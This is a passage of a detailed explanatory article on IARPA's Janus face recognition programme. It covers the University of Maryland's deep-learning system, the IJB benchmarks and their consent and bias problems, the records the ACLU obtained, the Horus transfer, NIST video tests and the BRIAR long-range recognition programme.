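A second network finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and the system uses them to align the face. This corrects for a tilted head or a distant face but not for a head turned to the side, so the later networks have to process the face in that pose.

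Two large convolutional networks then turn each aligned face into a list of 512 numbers. A convolutional network passes an image through many layers of small filters, which respond to edges and textures at first and to larger shapes in later layers. Maryland trained both networks on 5.6 million images of about 58,000 people, with the task of naming the person in each image. Let *f*(*x*) be the list that a network produces for image *x*. For each person *j*, the network also learns a list of weights *W*ⱼ and a constant *b*ⱼ. It gives the correct person *y* the probability

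exp(*W*ᵧ · *f*(*x*) + *b*ᵧ) / Σⱼ exp(*W*ⱼ · *f*(*x*) + *b*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all 58,000 people. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability. Once training ends, the developers discard the naming step and keep *f*(*x*), which also works for people the network has never seen.

This standard method has a weakness with bad pictures. A network tends to give sharp photographs lists of greater length, in the geometric sense of the square root of the sum of the squares, and training then pays more attention to them. Maryland's answer, called Crystal Loss, was to add the condition

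‖*f*(*x*)‖ = *α*,

which fixes the length at the same value for every image. Blurred and sharp faces then count equally in training, and the lists for one person end up closer together. The team set *α* to 50 for one network and 40 for the other.

A further step shortens each list from 512 numbers to 128. It uses triplets of images, in which *a* and *p* show the same person and *n* shows somebody else. The software looks for a matrix *M* for which

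(*Ma*) · (*Mp*) > (*Ma*) · (*Mn*),

so that images of one person score higher together than images of two people.

The system makes a template by averaging the lists within each photograph or video and then averaging the results, so a video of a thousand frames counts no more than a single photograph. It compares two templates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and averages the scores from the two networks.

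This met IARPA's demand for one template from all the pictures, but much more simply than Burge had imagined, with no three-dimensional head and no model of muscles or skin. Ranjan and colleagues found that plain averaging did as well as published methods that learn how much weight to give each picture. At four bytes a number, the template's two lists of 128 numbers take up about a kilobyte, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the 32 megabytes that IARPA allowed.

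### Results from 2015 to 2018

The table gives the share of matching pairs that software accepted at three false match rates. Klare and colleagues measured the first system, which they described as government software designed for unconstrained faces. Ranjan and colleagues reported the other figures.

| System | Benchmark | False match rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government software, 2015 | IJB-A | 40.6% | 19.8% | not reported |
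| Maryland, Chen and colleagues | IJB-A | 88.9% | 76.0% | not reported |
| Maryland, 2018 | IJB-A | 96.9% | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Government software, 2017 | IJB-B | 60.0% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Maryland, 2018 | IJB-B | 97.3% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Maryland, 2018 | IJB-C | 97.9% | 95.9% | 92.5% |

In 2018 Maryland's system exceeded Burge's 85% target for the last phase on all three benchmarks, at the strictest false match rate. Searches improved just as much. On IJB-A, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate fell from 95.3% with the government software in 2015 to 8.0% with Maryland's system.

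Those searches used galleries of about 112 people. Ranjan and colleagues also tested their system on an unreleased Janus set of still photographs, with a gallery of 1.1 million. The system ranked the right person first 97% of the time. With a threshold, its miss rate was 13% at a false alarm rate of 1%, 24% at 0.1% and 70% at 0.01%. An unattended system set to raise few false alarms would therefore have missed many people whom an analyst reading every candidate list would have found.

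Verification also became much harder at stricter settings. On IJB-C, at a false match rate of one in a million, the two networks together accepted only 69.5% of matching pairs. One of them alone accepted 76.4%, so averaging their scores, which helped at looser settings, lowered the acceptance rate here. These figures are also less certain because they depend on very few false matches. With the 15.6 million pairs in IJB-C, a rate of one in a million allows about 16 false matches, and the rate of one in a hundred million, for which Ranjan and colleagues also give a score, allows less than one. A search of a national database needs settings at least this strict to keep false alarms down.

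Scores on IJB-C have kept rising since Janus ended. By the mid-2020s the best published systems accepted about 97 to 98% of matching pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%, compared with Maryland's 92.5%. The test now leaves little room for improvement, much like Labeled Faces in the Wild before it.

### How much of the progress came from Janus

IARPA says that Janus "dramatically improved the performance of facial recognition software". The figures support a large improvement in the software Janus funded, but they don't show how much of that improvement would have happened anyway, because deep learning was transforming the whole field in the same years.

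Companies had already shown what large networks could do when trained on many faces. Facebook trained a system on 4 million photographs of more than 4,000 people in 2014, and Google trained one on about 200 million images of 8 million people in 2015. Neither released its photographs. Maryland built on this work and on other public research. It adapted an existing general object detector to find faces and took the designs of its two main networks from general image recognition. About 3.5 million of its 5.6 million training images came from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity pictures that Microsoft had published.

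Maryland's own additions were the changes for tiny faces, the landmark network, Crystal Loss, the triplet step and UMDFaces, a collection that supplied the remaining training images. The team's 2018 system was trained on 5.6 million images, up from about half a million for its earlier system, but it also used deeper networks and a new training method. The gain on IJB-A, from 76.0% to 95.2% at a false match rate of 0.1%, can't be divided among these causes. Chris Boehnen, a later IARPA programme manager, credited rapid progress in the field "in large part" to the availability of unconstrained training data, according to an announcement reported in Intelligence Community News (*IARPA launches Face Recognition Prize Challenge*).

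Most of the training data came from outside the programme. *WebFace260M* (2021) lists the public training collections by size. UMDFaces has about 8,000 people and 300,000 images, and MS-Celeb-1M has 100,000 people and 10 million images. The benchmarks were probably Janus's most distinctive contribution. Facebook and Google kept their largest collections private, but any laboratory could download IJB-A and compare its results on faces in every pose with those of other laboratories.

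That openness made quality control harder. Researchers ran the IJB-A tests on their own machines, and NIST hoped to collect the results and publish a report ranking them. Most groups never submitted theirs, and NIST abandoned the report after 2017 because it did not track the state of the art. NIST recommends its vendor tests for reliable comparisons because developers never see the images used in them.

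### The 2017 prize challenge

IARPA used a sealed test to assess the state of unconstrained face recognition worldwide. NIST ran this test, the Face Recognition Prize Challenge, from June to September 2017, and 16 developers submitted 41 algorithms. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017*, one part tested verification on press and social media photographs, and the other searched for faces from surveillance video in galleries of up to 691,000 portraits.

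The test pictures included people who were unaware of the camera or did not engage with it, some of them backlit, far away or in profile, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge*. Developers could not tune their software to these pictures. The judges, who came from IARPA, NIST and the Department of Homeland Security, ranked the search entries by miss rate at a false alarm rate of no more than one in 1,000, as Biometric Update's *IARPA, NIST hosting face recognition challenge to improve accuracy* reported. This rule favoured software that rarely returned matches for people who were not in the database, an ability that the Janus target for candidate lists had not measured.

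Yitu, a start-up from Shanghai, won the prize for search accuracy. NTechLab, a Russian company, won for verification accuracy and for search speed. Identity Week's *Russian and Chinese firms win face recognition contest* reported the same winners. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition improving 'at breakneck speeds'* (2017) explained that IARPA wanted search time to stay constant as the gallery grew, a stricter aim than the logarithmic growth Burge had asked for.

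None of the four Janus contractors won a prize, and neither did any American company. The contest shows that by 2017 companies outside the programme were producing the most accurate software for some of the problems IARPA had created Janus to solve. Any advantage that American agencies gained from Janus would therefore have been short-lived, unless it came from the data and tools the programme left behind. The results do not show that Janus had failed, since its purpose was to widen what software could do and the winners may have learned from its published methods and benchmarks.

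### The software after the research ended

The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Tackle Facial Verification Software Head On* reported that Mukh Technologies, a university spin-off, set out to sell Maryland's software. Rama Chellappa, who led the research, hoped it would improve safety at sports grounds and banks and help rescue missing and exploited children. Maryland also delivered a version to IARPA in spring 2020, and the Army Research Laboratory received the code for further development. According to Gizmodo, Janus work also went into Horus, a face search tool for the Defense Department.

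Adams and colleagues reported that the Army laboratory had access to Defense Department records on 7.8 million people, with 24.3 million images, and removed the names before using them. The researchers adapted the software to run on several linked computers, which cut the training time on records of 300,000 people from about three weeks to less than two days. They then trained 45 models on different selections of the records, the largest with 2.3 million people and 17 million images. Accuracy improved considerably as the number of people increased from 300,000 to one million, and much less after that.

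The results depended on the kind of photograph. On Defense Department pictures kept out of training, the best new models ranked the right person first more than 99% of the time, compared with about 96% for Maryland's version. At a false match rate of one in ten million, they accepted 99% of matching pairs, while Maryland's version accepted 90%. But Maryland's version generally did better on IJB-C. The researchers thought this was because of the department's pictures, which looked like driving licence photographs, with little expression and fairly even light, and mostly showed men from a limited region.

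A benchmark score is therefore only a rough guide to how software will perform for a particular agency. Maryland's version did better than the other on celebrities in every pose but worse on staged photographs. An agency that searches staged photographs gained more from retraining the Janus code on its own records than it would have from software that scored a few points higher on IJB-C.

### The people in the photographs

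Unlike the FERET volunteers of the 1990s, the people in the Janus benchmarks had not signed a release. Klare and colleagues described a process in which staff chose a name, searched for pictures and downloaded them, with no step for contacting the person. For IJB-B, Whitelam and colleagues automated more of this process. They ranked candidate names by the number of videos available, and software collected pictures from YouTube, Google and Yahoo and kept those with a suitable licence.

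In the readme file for IJB-C, NIST describes the people in the set as "celebrities and Internet personalities". The artist Adam Harvey traces the origins of face collections in his project Exposing.ai. Its page *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* notes that many of the 3,531 people are activists, artists, journalists, foreign politicians and public speakers, and that the set includes their names. Harvey traced 5,757 of the photographs, about a quarter of the total, to the picture-sharing site Flickr. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that IJB-C included Jillian York, a free-expression campaigner at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, without her knowledge.

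The researchers had a reasonable case for what they did. Software that works badly on difficult pictures can lead to false accusations, and measuring its errors requires such pictures and the correct names. Most of the people had appeared in public, and the benchmarks were meant to score software rather than to find anyone. They also included far fewer people than the 58,000 whose faces Maryland used for training. Unlike many earlier collections, the Janus sets used pictures with their owners' permission, and Klare and colleagues listed clear authority for redistribution as one of their contributions.

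However, a Creative Commons licence gives permission only from the copyright holder, usually the photographer, and not from the people in the picture. Whitelam and colleagues criticised earlier sets for lacking legal authority over "data copyrights", which suggests that they regarded the question as one of copyright. The purpose of the research matters too. A campaigner who agrees to be photographed at a conference has not agreed to help an intelligence agency improve face recognition, and may be among the people with most reason to fear it. How much this matters depends mainly on whether appearing in public implies accepting such uses. Even someone who thinks it does could expect the makers to have told people and let them withdraw, which would have taken little effort for a few thousand well-known names.

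The choice of people also affected what the benchmarks could measure. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru labelled the people in IJB-A by skin type and sex, and found that 79.6% had lighter skin and only 4.4%, or about 22 of the 500, were women with darker skin. Software could fail on many of these women and barely lower its overall score, and a separate error rate for them would be based on very few people.

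Klare and colleagues tried to make IJB-A varied and claimed it had the widest geographic spread of any public face collection, but 284 of its 500 people came from Europe or North America and 41 from Africa. Geographic variety did not guarantee a range of skin colours. They had the data to check this, because they had recorded each person's skin colour in six categories and used it to choose the verification pairs. Whitelam and colleagues aimed for a more even geographic spread in IJB-B.

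On 14 March 2023 NIST stopped distributing IJB-A, IJB-B and IJB-C, giving no reason in its notice. The decision kept new laboratories from obtaining the pictures from NIST but did not recall copies already downloaded, and Adams and colleagues were still publishing results on IJB-C that December.

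## What the released Janus records show about aims and users

On 7 March 2023 the Washington Post reported on thousands of pages of internal government papers about Janus, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, had obtained through a lawsuit. The papers gave new details about how far officials hoped the software would reach and which agencies received it. NIST withdrew the Janus benchmarks one week after the report, though the timing may be a coincidence.

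### How the records came out

In the *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2019), dated 18 January, the ACLU and its Massachusetts branch asked the Department of Justice, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) for 20 kinds of record on face, voice and gait recognition, all from 2015 onwards. They did not ask about Janus by name, but the list included contracts, accuracy tests, counts of searches and arrests, and any messages about identifying protesters or people in contact with journalists.

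According to the ACLU's *Complaint* (2019), the FBI closed three of the 20 categories within three weeks and declined to speed up the rest. The DEA gave itself ten more days in February and was still working on its answer in April. The Department of Justice did not reply. On 31 October 2019, having received no records, the two ACLU groups sued all three in federal court in Massachusetts. When the ACLU announced the suit, Kade Crockford of the Massachusetts branch said that accountability was impossible without transparency.

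The Janus papers probably came from the FBI's files because FBI scientists had worked with the programme's leaders. The latest date from 2019. The ACLU shared them with the Post and the technology site Gizmodo but has not posted them on its pages about the case. The national ACLU's case page (2019) lists only the complaint and three exhibits. The latest update listed on the ACLU of Massachusetts' *ACLU v. Department of Justice* (2019) is from the day of filing. Neither page mentions a ruling or a later release, although the court's docket may hold more. After the Post's article, a notice on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, described the suit as still under way.

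Almost everything the public knows about the records therefore comes from a few screenshots and the passages that reporters chose to quote. The thousands of pages they came from may contain much that would change how those passages read, in either direction.

### The stated ambitions

Gizmodo's *The FBI Tested Facial Recognition Software on Americans for Years* quotes the programme's goal at launch as "radically expanding the scenarios in which automated face recognition can establish identity". IARPA had never hidden this aim, and Security Magazine's *Intelligence Agency Seeks to Upgrade Facial Recognition with 'Janus'* (2013) covered it before the research began. IARPA also expected its contractors to publish in academic journals and counted the papers among the work they had to deliver, as Burge told them in 2013.

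The second aim was scale. Common Dreams (2023), a news site that reprinted long passages of the Post's article, describes a 2019 presentation in which an IARPA programme manager said the goals of Janus had included "scaling to support millions of subjects" and quickly identifying faces seen from partly obstructed angles. Here too there was a public precedent, because Burge had already asked in his slides for software that could handle "an arbitrarily large number of subjects", though the target for the last phase was only 10,000.

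In Janus documents a subject is usually a person whose face the system stores, so "millions of subjects" describes the size of the gallery, not how many passers-by a camera would scan. A gallery of that size was ordinary for a police agency by then. The FBI could already search more than 30 million photographs, according to the ACLU's complaint. The phrase could equally describe a detective searching a national mugshot collection with one frame of video or a system that holds the faces of most adults in a city.

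According to the Post's 2023 article, as reprinted by Common Dreams, researchers trained one version of the system to identify faces over half a mile (about 800 metres) away. Gizmodo reported an upper limit of 1,000 metres that year. Neither article gave an error rate. The test footage that Janus researchers shared with other laboratories covered shorter distances. The 2018 surveillance set, IJB-S, reached about 150 metres. *Semi Supervised Cross Spectral Face Recognition With Small Datasets* (Nanduri, 2024) describes a 2019 set that reached 500 metres, recorded by fixed and body-worn cameras in infrared as well as visible light.

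Officials regarded the problem as unsolved. In a September 2019 notice, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cited Janus as an example of recent progress, but wrote that blur, noise, low resolution and turbulent air remained difficult. It added that there had been little research on steep views from rooftops and drones. Biometric Update's *IARPA seeks information on long range biometric recognition and identification technologies* quotes the notice. The half-mile figure is therefore better understood as a target than as a distance at which the software worked reliably.

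The released papers also show that officials wanted software for "truly unconstrained face imagery" from public surveillance cameras, including those in subway stations and on street corners. Gizmodo also lists drones and police officers' body cameras as sources. Researchers were to make it possible to follow one face across several videos and camera angles, according to Techdirt's *FBI, Defense Department Worked Together To Develop Facial Recognition Tech For Drones*, a commentary hostile to the programme. One FBI scientist called mobile phones and social media some of the "biggest enablers of better face recognition".

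### Whether officials wrote of ubiquitous use

Several critics interpreted these passages as evidence that the government was planning to watch everyone. IARPA's public description of Janus, Burge's slides, and the passages that reporters have quoted from the released records do not mention ubiquitous use. IARPA describes the software as a help to analysts who have more images than they can look through.

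The critics themselves introduced the language of mass surveillance. Gizmodo wrote of a "blanket of cameras" like those in China. On the day of the Post's report, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2023), a privacy group in New York, condemned research on "wide-area" face recognition. In its January 2019 request, months before it received any records, the ACLU had warned that the technology could let the government "pervasively track people's movements and associations." Its concern did not come from the Janus papers, though they gave it much more to cite.

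The critics still have a serious argument, whether or not anyone wrote the word "ubiquitous". Tracking people throughout a city requires software that works on ordinary street cameras, recognizes turned and half-hidden faces, searches a very large gallery and links one person's appearances from camera to camera. Janus officials asked for each of these capabilities. If the research succeeded, the remaining obstacles would be money, access to cameras, and law. Techdirt goes further, arguing that nobody spends six years on such technology without a strong wish to use it.

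The technical goals of Janus alone cannot show how officials meant to use the software. IARPA funds risky research, much of which agencies never adopt, and officials who wanted to use the software may have wanted it only for a few recordings after a crime. An investigator with footage of a bombing also needs software that works on street cameras and follows a suspect from one to the next. Evidence about who received the software, and for what work, is more useful.

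### The staged collection of 2017

Researchers needed surveillance footage in which they knew the name of every person, so in 2017 they paid dozens of volunteers to act out everyday situations at a Defense Department training site made to look like a hospital, a subway station, an outdoor market and a school. The cameras produced thousands of videos and images. Some came from a small fixed-wing drone, according to a document quoted by Gizmodo.

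This is almost certainly the footage behind IJB-S. *Video Face Recognition* (2019), which tested software on that set, lists 350 surveillance videos totalling 30 hours, with 5,656 still images and 202 videos of the people to be recognised. IJB-S has 202 people, more than "dozens" suggests, and the published accounts don't explain the difference.

The set came with five search tests. In three of them, the software had to find people from the surveillance footage in a gallery of good photographs, some posed like police booking pictures. Another tested whether it could recognise a person seen on one surveillance camera in footage from another. The last searched a gallery of booking pictures for people seen in the drone video. These tests closely match the aims in the released papers, and laboratories outside the government could see the tests long before the Post's article appeared.

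The subway station used in the tests was a set, and the people in it were paid to be there, but some headlines gave a very different impression. Gizmodo's American edition ran a headline saying that the FBI had tested the software "on Americans for Years", and *The FBI Tested New Facial Recognition Software on Subways and Street Corners* (2023), from its Australian edition, placed the tests in real public spaces. The drone "flown over a marketplace" in Gizmodo's article was probably above the mock market at the same site. None of the reports cites a record of the FBI running Janus software on passengers or pedestrians without their knowledge.

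The headlines were wrong about the volunteers, but Janus did use the faces of people who had not agreed to take part, most clearly in the web pictures in IJB-C. The reports show that people were photographed in public life and later put into a test set, but they contain no example of the government identifying people as they went about their day. A fair headline would have distinguished the two.

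The choice of scenes is also weak evidence of the intended use. Critics could reasonably ask why an intelligence programme practised in a school and a hospital, which sound like American civilian life. But armies train in imitation towns for operations abroad, and rescue services train in them for attacks at home. Using an existing site would also have been cheaper than building one, whatever the intended use.

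### The transfer to Horus

The Department of Homeland Security tested the Janus software while the research was still going on. FedScoop reported on CHEXIA, a project of the department's science office and the child exploitation unit of Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Staff tested several face recognition programs on images that investigators had seized. They planned to build the best one into free forensic tools for police, aiming to finish by December 2018. The department announced that "thus far" the Janus algorithms were outperforming all others on "this very difficult data set".

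CHEXIA is the best evidence in favour of Janus. Children in abuse images rarely face the camera in good light, and identifying a victim can end the abuse. Investigators already had the images, so the project needed no cameras in public places. CHEXIA was also a domestic use by a law enforcement agency, two years before the programme formally ended.

The Janus work spread more widely through Horus, a web-based face search tool. According to Gizmodo, the government provided Horus, which included the Janus work, to the Defense Department's Combating Terrorism Technical Support Office. From there, Techdirt reports, it reached at least six other federal agencies, including Homeland Security. The accounts don't include the names of the other agencies, the number of people who had access, or the galleries they could search.

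Reports differ on who owned Horus. Biometric Update's *US allegedly developing domestic biometric surveillance; opposition mounts* calls it "the FBI's Horus search tool". Techdirt says that IARPA funded both Janus and Horus, but also describes Horus as a search tool that existed before it gained the Janus software. Both reports summarize the same article in the Post.

A 2020 government purchase request gives a different name, "Noblis Horus." Homeland Security officials sought software to help identify members of transnational gangs around Washington, D.C., and required the supplier to connect it to that system, as Biometric Update's *Feds want to apply face recognition, data analysis to transnational gangs* reported. Noblis is the contractor that led the work on the Janus benchmarks. Its list of research papers, *Facial Recognition*, includes the 2019 set with the body-worn cameras.

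Noblis therefore probably built Horus or at least supplied it. The request was not written in response to the Post's story, and officials who wanted two systems connected had a practical reason to get the name right. The description of Horus as the FBI's tool looks like a mistake, since two other summaries of the same article connect it with the Defense Department, though the FBI may also have used it. None of the accounts cites a contract, so it is unclear who paid for Horus and whether the government or Noblis held the rights to it.

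In the gang request, Homeland Security sought a version of the Gang Intelligence Application, a database that officials in Lehigh County, Pennsylvania, had developed. The new version would collect social media posts, videos, photographs and face templates, and display links between people, places, vehicles and weapons. Officials intended to connect it to Horus so that ICE officers could more easily identify gang members and their associates. A false match could do serious harm by linking a stranger to a gang and then to everyone the gang knows. Biometric Update's report does not state whether a supplier delivered the connection.

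### What officials and researchers said in reply

In public filings that the Post quoted, IARPA defended Janus as science, saying that the programme had advanced "virtually every aspect of fundamental face recognition research". It also called its algorithms "twice as accurate" as the most common government-owned software. That claim is vague because the ratio depends on the threshold. On IJB-B, Maryland's 2018 system accepted 1.6 times as many matching pairs as the government software at a false match rate of 1%, and 5.6 times as many at 0.01%. "Twice as accurate" is within that range but understates the gain at strict settings. How much of the gain IARPA can claim is less clear, given what companies were achieving in the same years.

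IARPA said less about how the technology was used. A spokeswoman told the Post that the agency concentrates on developing the technology rather than on how others apply it. That describes IARPA's job accurately, and few research funders control what happens to their results. But the answer is less convincing here because IARPA had asked from the beginning for software that worked for analysts, and later paid for extra work to prepare it for users. The FBI said it was committed to responsible use that "appropriately respects individuals' privacy and civil liberties". A Defense Department official acknowledged the Post's questions but did not answer them.

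Another defence came from an academic researcher on the project, who told the Post that federal agents tried to distinguish between what they intended to use at home and what they wanted for other parts of the world. The June 2013 briefing gives this some support. At that briefing, IARPA described its mission as securing an "overwhelming intelligence advantage over our future adversaries", and the office that ran Janus also worked on reaching "hard targets in denied areas". But Burge's main example at the briefing was the Boston Marathon bombing, which took place in the United States.

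None of the reports quotes a written rule that put the distinction between foreign and domestic use into effect. Without one, the distinction depended on the intentions of the officials involved. By 2018 Homeland Security was already testing the software for its own investigations, so the research as a whole was not confined to foreign use. The tests don't show that anyone broke a promise, because the agents may have meant only to keep long-range surveillance abroad.

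The Post reported that Erik Learned-Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who took part in the research, always had a question at the back of his mind: "What does the intelligence community really want to do with this stuff?" His unease is not evidence of a hidden plan, but it suggests that at least one researcher close to the work never got a full answer, even though IARPA published the technical goals in detail.

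Nathan Freed Wessler, deputy director of the ACLU's project on speech, privacy and technology, called the use of the tool for mass surveillance in the United States a "nightmare scenario". Wessler argued that it could let the government follow as many people as it liked for as long as it liked. More accurate software makes this objection stronger, so officials can't answer it with IARPA's accuracy figures. They would have to point to limits on use, such as a warrant requirement, and no federal law restricted the government's use of face recognition when the records came out. That same day, several members of Congress reintroduced a bill for a moratorium.

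Meg Foster, a fellow at the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, told Gizmodo that the government had developed the technology first and left the consequences for later, while the number of wrongful arrests involving face recognition was growing. In Foster's view, the most vulnerable people would suffer first, and the end of Janus in 2020 was little comfort. Supporters could reply that many errors come from poor images, which Janus software handled far better than the software police had been using. That reply has some force for a single search but less for a network of cameras, because so many people walk past them.

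### Gaps in the released records

The ACLU had asked the FBI for monthly counts of its face searches and of the arrests they contributed to. The accounts of the release contain no such counts for Janus or any other software. They also include no case of an agency using Horus to find somebody, or of anyone connecting Janus software to live public cameras. Such uses could have happened without appearing in the released records.

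Part of the reason is how the ACLU framed its request in 2019, when it was mainly interested in the FBI's own searches and in products from Amazon and Microsoft. It asked for records created after 1 January 2015, so the request did not cover the planning of Janus in 2013 and 2014. The papers also stop in 2019, before the Maryland team delivered its version to IARPA and before Homeland Security asked for the link between Horus and the gang database. The suit named only the Department of Justice and two of its agencies, not IARPA, which paid for Janus, or the Defense Department, which received Horus. The files of IARPA and the Defense Department are the most likely place to find an answer to Learned-Miller's question.

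## Recognition from long range and from the air, 2015–2026

The released Janus papers show that officials hoped to identify people in footage from street cameras and drones. NIST has measured how well software performs on such footage in two Face in Video Evaluations (FIVE), the first on software from 2015 and the second in 2024. Between the two tests, IARPA started the Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) programme. It aimed to identify people from hundreds of metres away or from the air, using body shape and gait (the way a person walks) as well as the face.

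### NIST's video tests of 2015 and 2024

Sixteen companies sent 36 algorithms to NIST for the first evaluation in December 2015. The people on film made no effort to show their faces and were mostly unaware of the cameras, according to *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017). The software usually had to find them in a gallery of posed portraits. The Department of Homeland Security supported the work, partly through an office concerned with checks on air travellers entering and leaving the country.

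The scenes ranged from easy to very hard. At a boarding gate, one webcam filmed 250 people passing a fixed point. Two webcams covered 375 people at a luggage rack, where resolution and head angles were poor. Eleven consumer cameras filmed a sports arena and ten professional cameras filmed a concourse, with about 50 people to recognise in each. A mixture of professional and older cameras covered a public space. The last set was television news footage of about 500 well-known people.

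NIST reused several of the scenes in 2024 to test 31 algorithms from 11 developers. Hom and colleagues compared the best result from each year, with the threshold set to allow the same number of false positives.

| Scene | People in gallery | Length of video | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | 0% |
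| Luggage rack | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The zeros are rounded from values below half a percent. Each figure is for the best algorithm in that scene, so a buyer who has to choose one product for every camera may do worse. The improvement is still large. In 2015 the best software missed more than a third of the people in the concourse. By 2024 it missed one in twenty, with about one false positive for every five hours of video.

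News footage was the hardest, even though NIST allowed one false positive for every seven minutes of it. Celebrities on television often turn well away from the camera, and the gallery pictures in this test were also uncontrolled. In the other scenes, the software could compare a poor image with a good portrait.

NIST did not know how many different people appeared in the 2015 footage, so the false positive counts cannot be converted into a false alarm rate.

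In 2017 Grother and colleagues concluded that recognising uncooperative people accurately required one of the few best algorithms, a small and carefully maintained gallery, expert placement of cameras and lights, and trials on site. They expected any software to miss some people who look down at a phone or stand behind someone taller. Someone who knows where the cameras are can evade them completely with a hat or a lowered head. They also warned that reviewers get bored when almost every alert is false. The 2024 results weaken the point about algorithms, since several hard scenes are now nearly solved, but software still cannot recognise a face that the camera did not capture.

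The 2015 evaluation excluded drones, gait and body shape. The 2024 evaluation, partly funded by IARPA, added outdoor video from 300 metres or more and from raised cameras, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). NIST planned to publish a full report by early 2025, then moved the date to mid-2025. In May 2026 its page on the evaluation still did not link to the report. The 2024 figures above come from a talk in April 2025.

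### What IARPA wanted from BRIAR

BRIAR began in November 2021 as a 48-month programme. According to IARPA's *BRIAR*, intelligence agencies need to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, and from watchtowers or drones that look down at an angle of 20 degrees or more. IARPA wanted complete systems that would detect and follow a person, extract features from the face and the whole body, and combine them into one match. It intended the results to support counterterrorism, border security, and the protection of critical infrastructure, transport facilities and military forces.

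ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Biometric Technology Research Program* (2022) named the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department as the intended users. It did not name the Department of Homeland Security, the main agency guarding American borders, although that department has its own intelligence offices. IARPA listed border security among BRIAR's purposes from the start, whereas the evidence that officials had domestic uses in mind for Janus came from a briefing and from later tests at Homeland Security.

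Seven organisations won full research contracts: Accenture Federal Services, Intelligent Automation, Kitware, Michigan State University, Systems & Technology Research, the University of Houston and USC. Carnegie Mellon University and General Electric had narrower ones. USC and Systems & Technology Research had both been Janus contractors. By June 2025, only Michigan State and Systems & Technology Research remained as prime contractors, according to IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025).

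DARPA's HumanID programme had already planned to combine gait and face recognition twenty years earlier. The body helps because a distant face covers too few pixels, while the body covers many more and stays visible when the person turns away. BRIAR's tests count a face as usable only if the head is at least 20 pixels high, at which point each pixel covers a little over a centimetre of the head.

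Existing military aircraft fell far short of the resolution needed to recognise faces over wide areas. The main example in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is Gorgon Stare, a Pentagon system that flew over Iraq and Afghanistan on MQ-9 drones. Its 368 cameras could watch a whole city from 7 kilometres up, with each pixel covering about 15 centimetres of ground. At that scale a head is one or two pixels, enough to follow a moving person but not to recognise one. To show heads 20 pixels high, the same sensor would have to cover less than a hundredth of the area. An aircraft can therefore watch a city or identify a few people in it, but it would need far more cameras to do both at once.

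Nguyen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on a BRIAR system, list covert observation among the advantages of surveillance from the air, since an aircraft can fly high enough to stay out of sight. This helps soldiers looking for people who plant bombs, but it also means that the people below cannot avoid the camera or object to it.

### Filming volunteers from a kilometre away

Public collections had almost no footage of this kind, so Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre in Tennessee, filmed its own. By January 2025 it had released 475,000 images and 3,450 hours of video of 1,760 people, according to *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025). The longest shots were taken from 1,000 metres, more than six times the range of the Janus surveillance footage, and the steepest cameras pointed down at 50 degrees. The collection had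 only indoor images of 587 of the people, who were included to enlarge the galleries and make searches harder.

Volunteers stood or walked inside a 10-by-10-metre square while cameras on the ground, masts, rooftops and drones filmed them. They pretended to take phone calls, stacked boxes and passed a heavy backpack to one another. Most changed clothes between sessions so that software could not identify them by their clothing. The fourth collection took place near Chicago in January 2023, in snow and cold that damaged several sensors.

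That collection also used an indoor street with false shopfronts, a parked car and a small market, in the Homeland Security Education Center of a local college. Volunteers there bought snacks with Monopoly money and received gift cards worth up to $175 for taking part, according to Rashid's article in the college newspaper, *National Lab Develops Face and Body Recognition Technology at COD*.

These people had agreed to take part, unlike those in the Janus web photographs. An ethics board approved the procedure, and each volunteer signed a consent form and could withdraw later. Oak Ridge labelled the recordings with numbers instead of names. Anyone who wants the data needs approval from the government sponsor, which protects the volunteers better than an open download would but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results contractors report.

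The volunteers in the third and fourth collections overwhelmingly described themselves as white. NIST has found that false alarm rates for face recognition can be many times higher for some groups than for others, so BRIAR's overall scores are of little use for estimating error rates for people who are not white.

Each search in BRIAR uses a clip of 5 to 15 seconds. The "simple" gallery has many photographs and videos of every person from different angles. In the "blended" gallery, 40% of the people have fewer pictures, some resembling mugshots and others resembling video from security checkpoints. Jager and colleagues explain that this imitates law enforcement databases. The developers were therefore preparing the software for police-style records as well as intelligence files, whoever would eventually use it.

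Oak Ridge itself warned in a report, quoted by Rashid, that without adequate controls such systems can be used to violate privacy and "suppress political opposition". The laboratory asked users to obey the law, be open about what they do and leave final decisions to people.

A test by outside researchers shows how difficult the footage is. In *Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?* (2024), an ordinary face recognition network accepted 44.5% of matching pairs in the closest BRIAR set and 13.5% in the most distant, at a false match rate of 0.1%.

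### How FarSight identifies a distant person

Michigan State University led FarSight, the best documented BRIAR system, with Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes its four stages.

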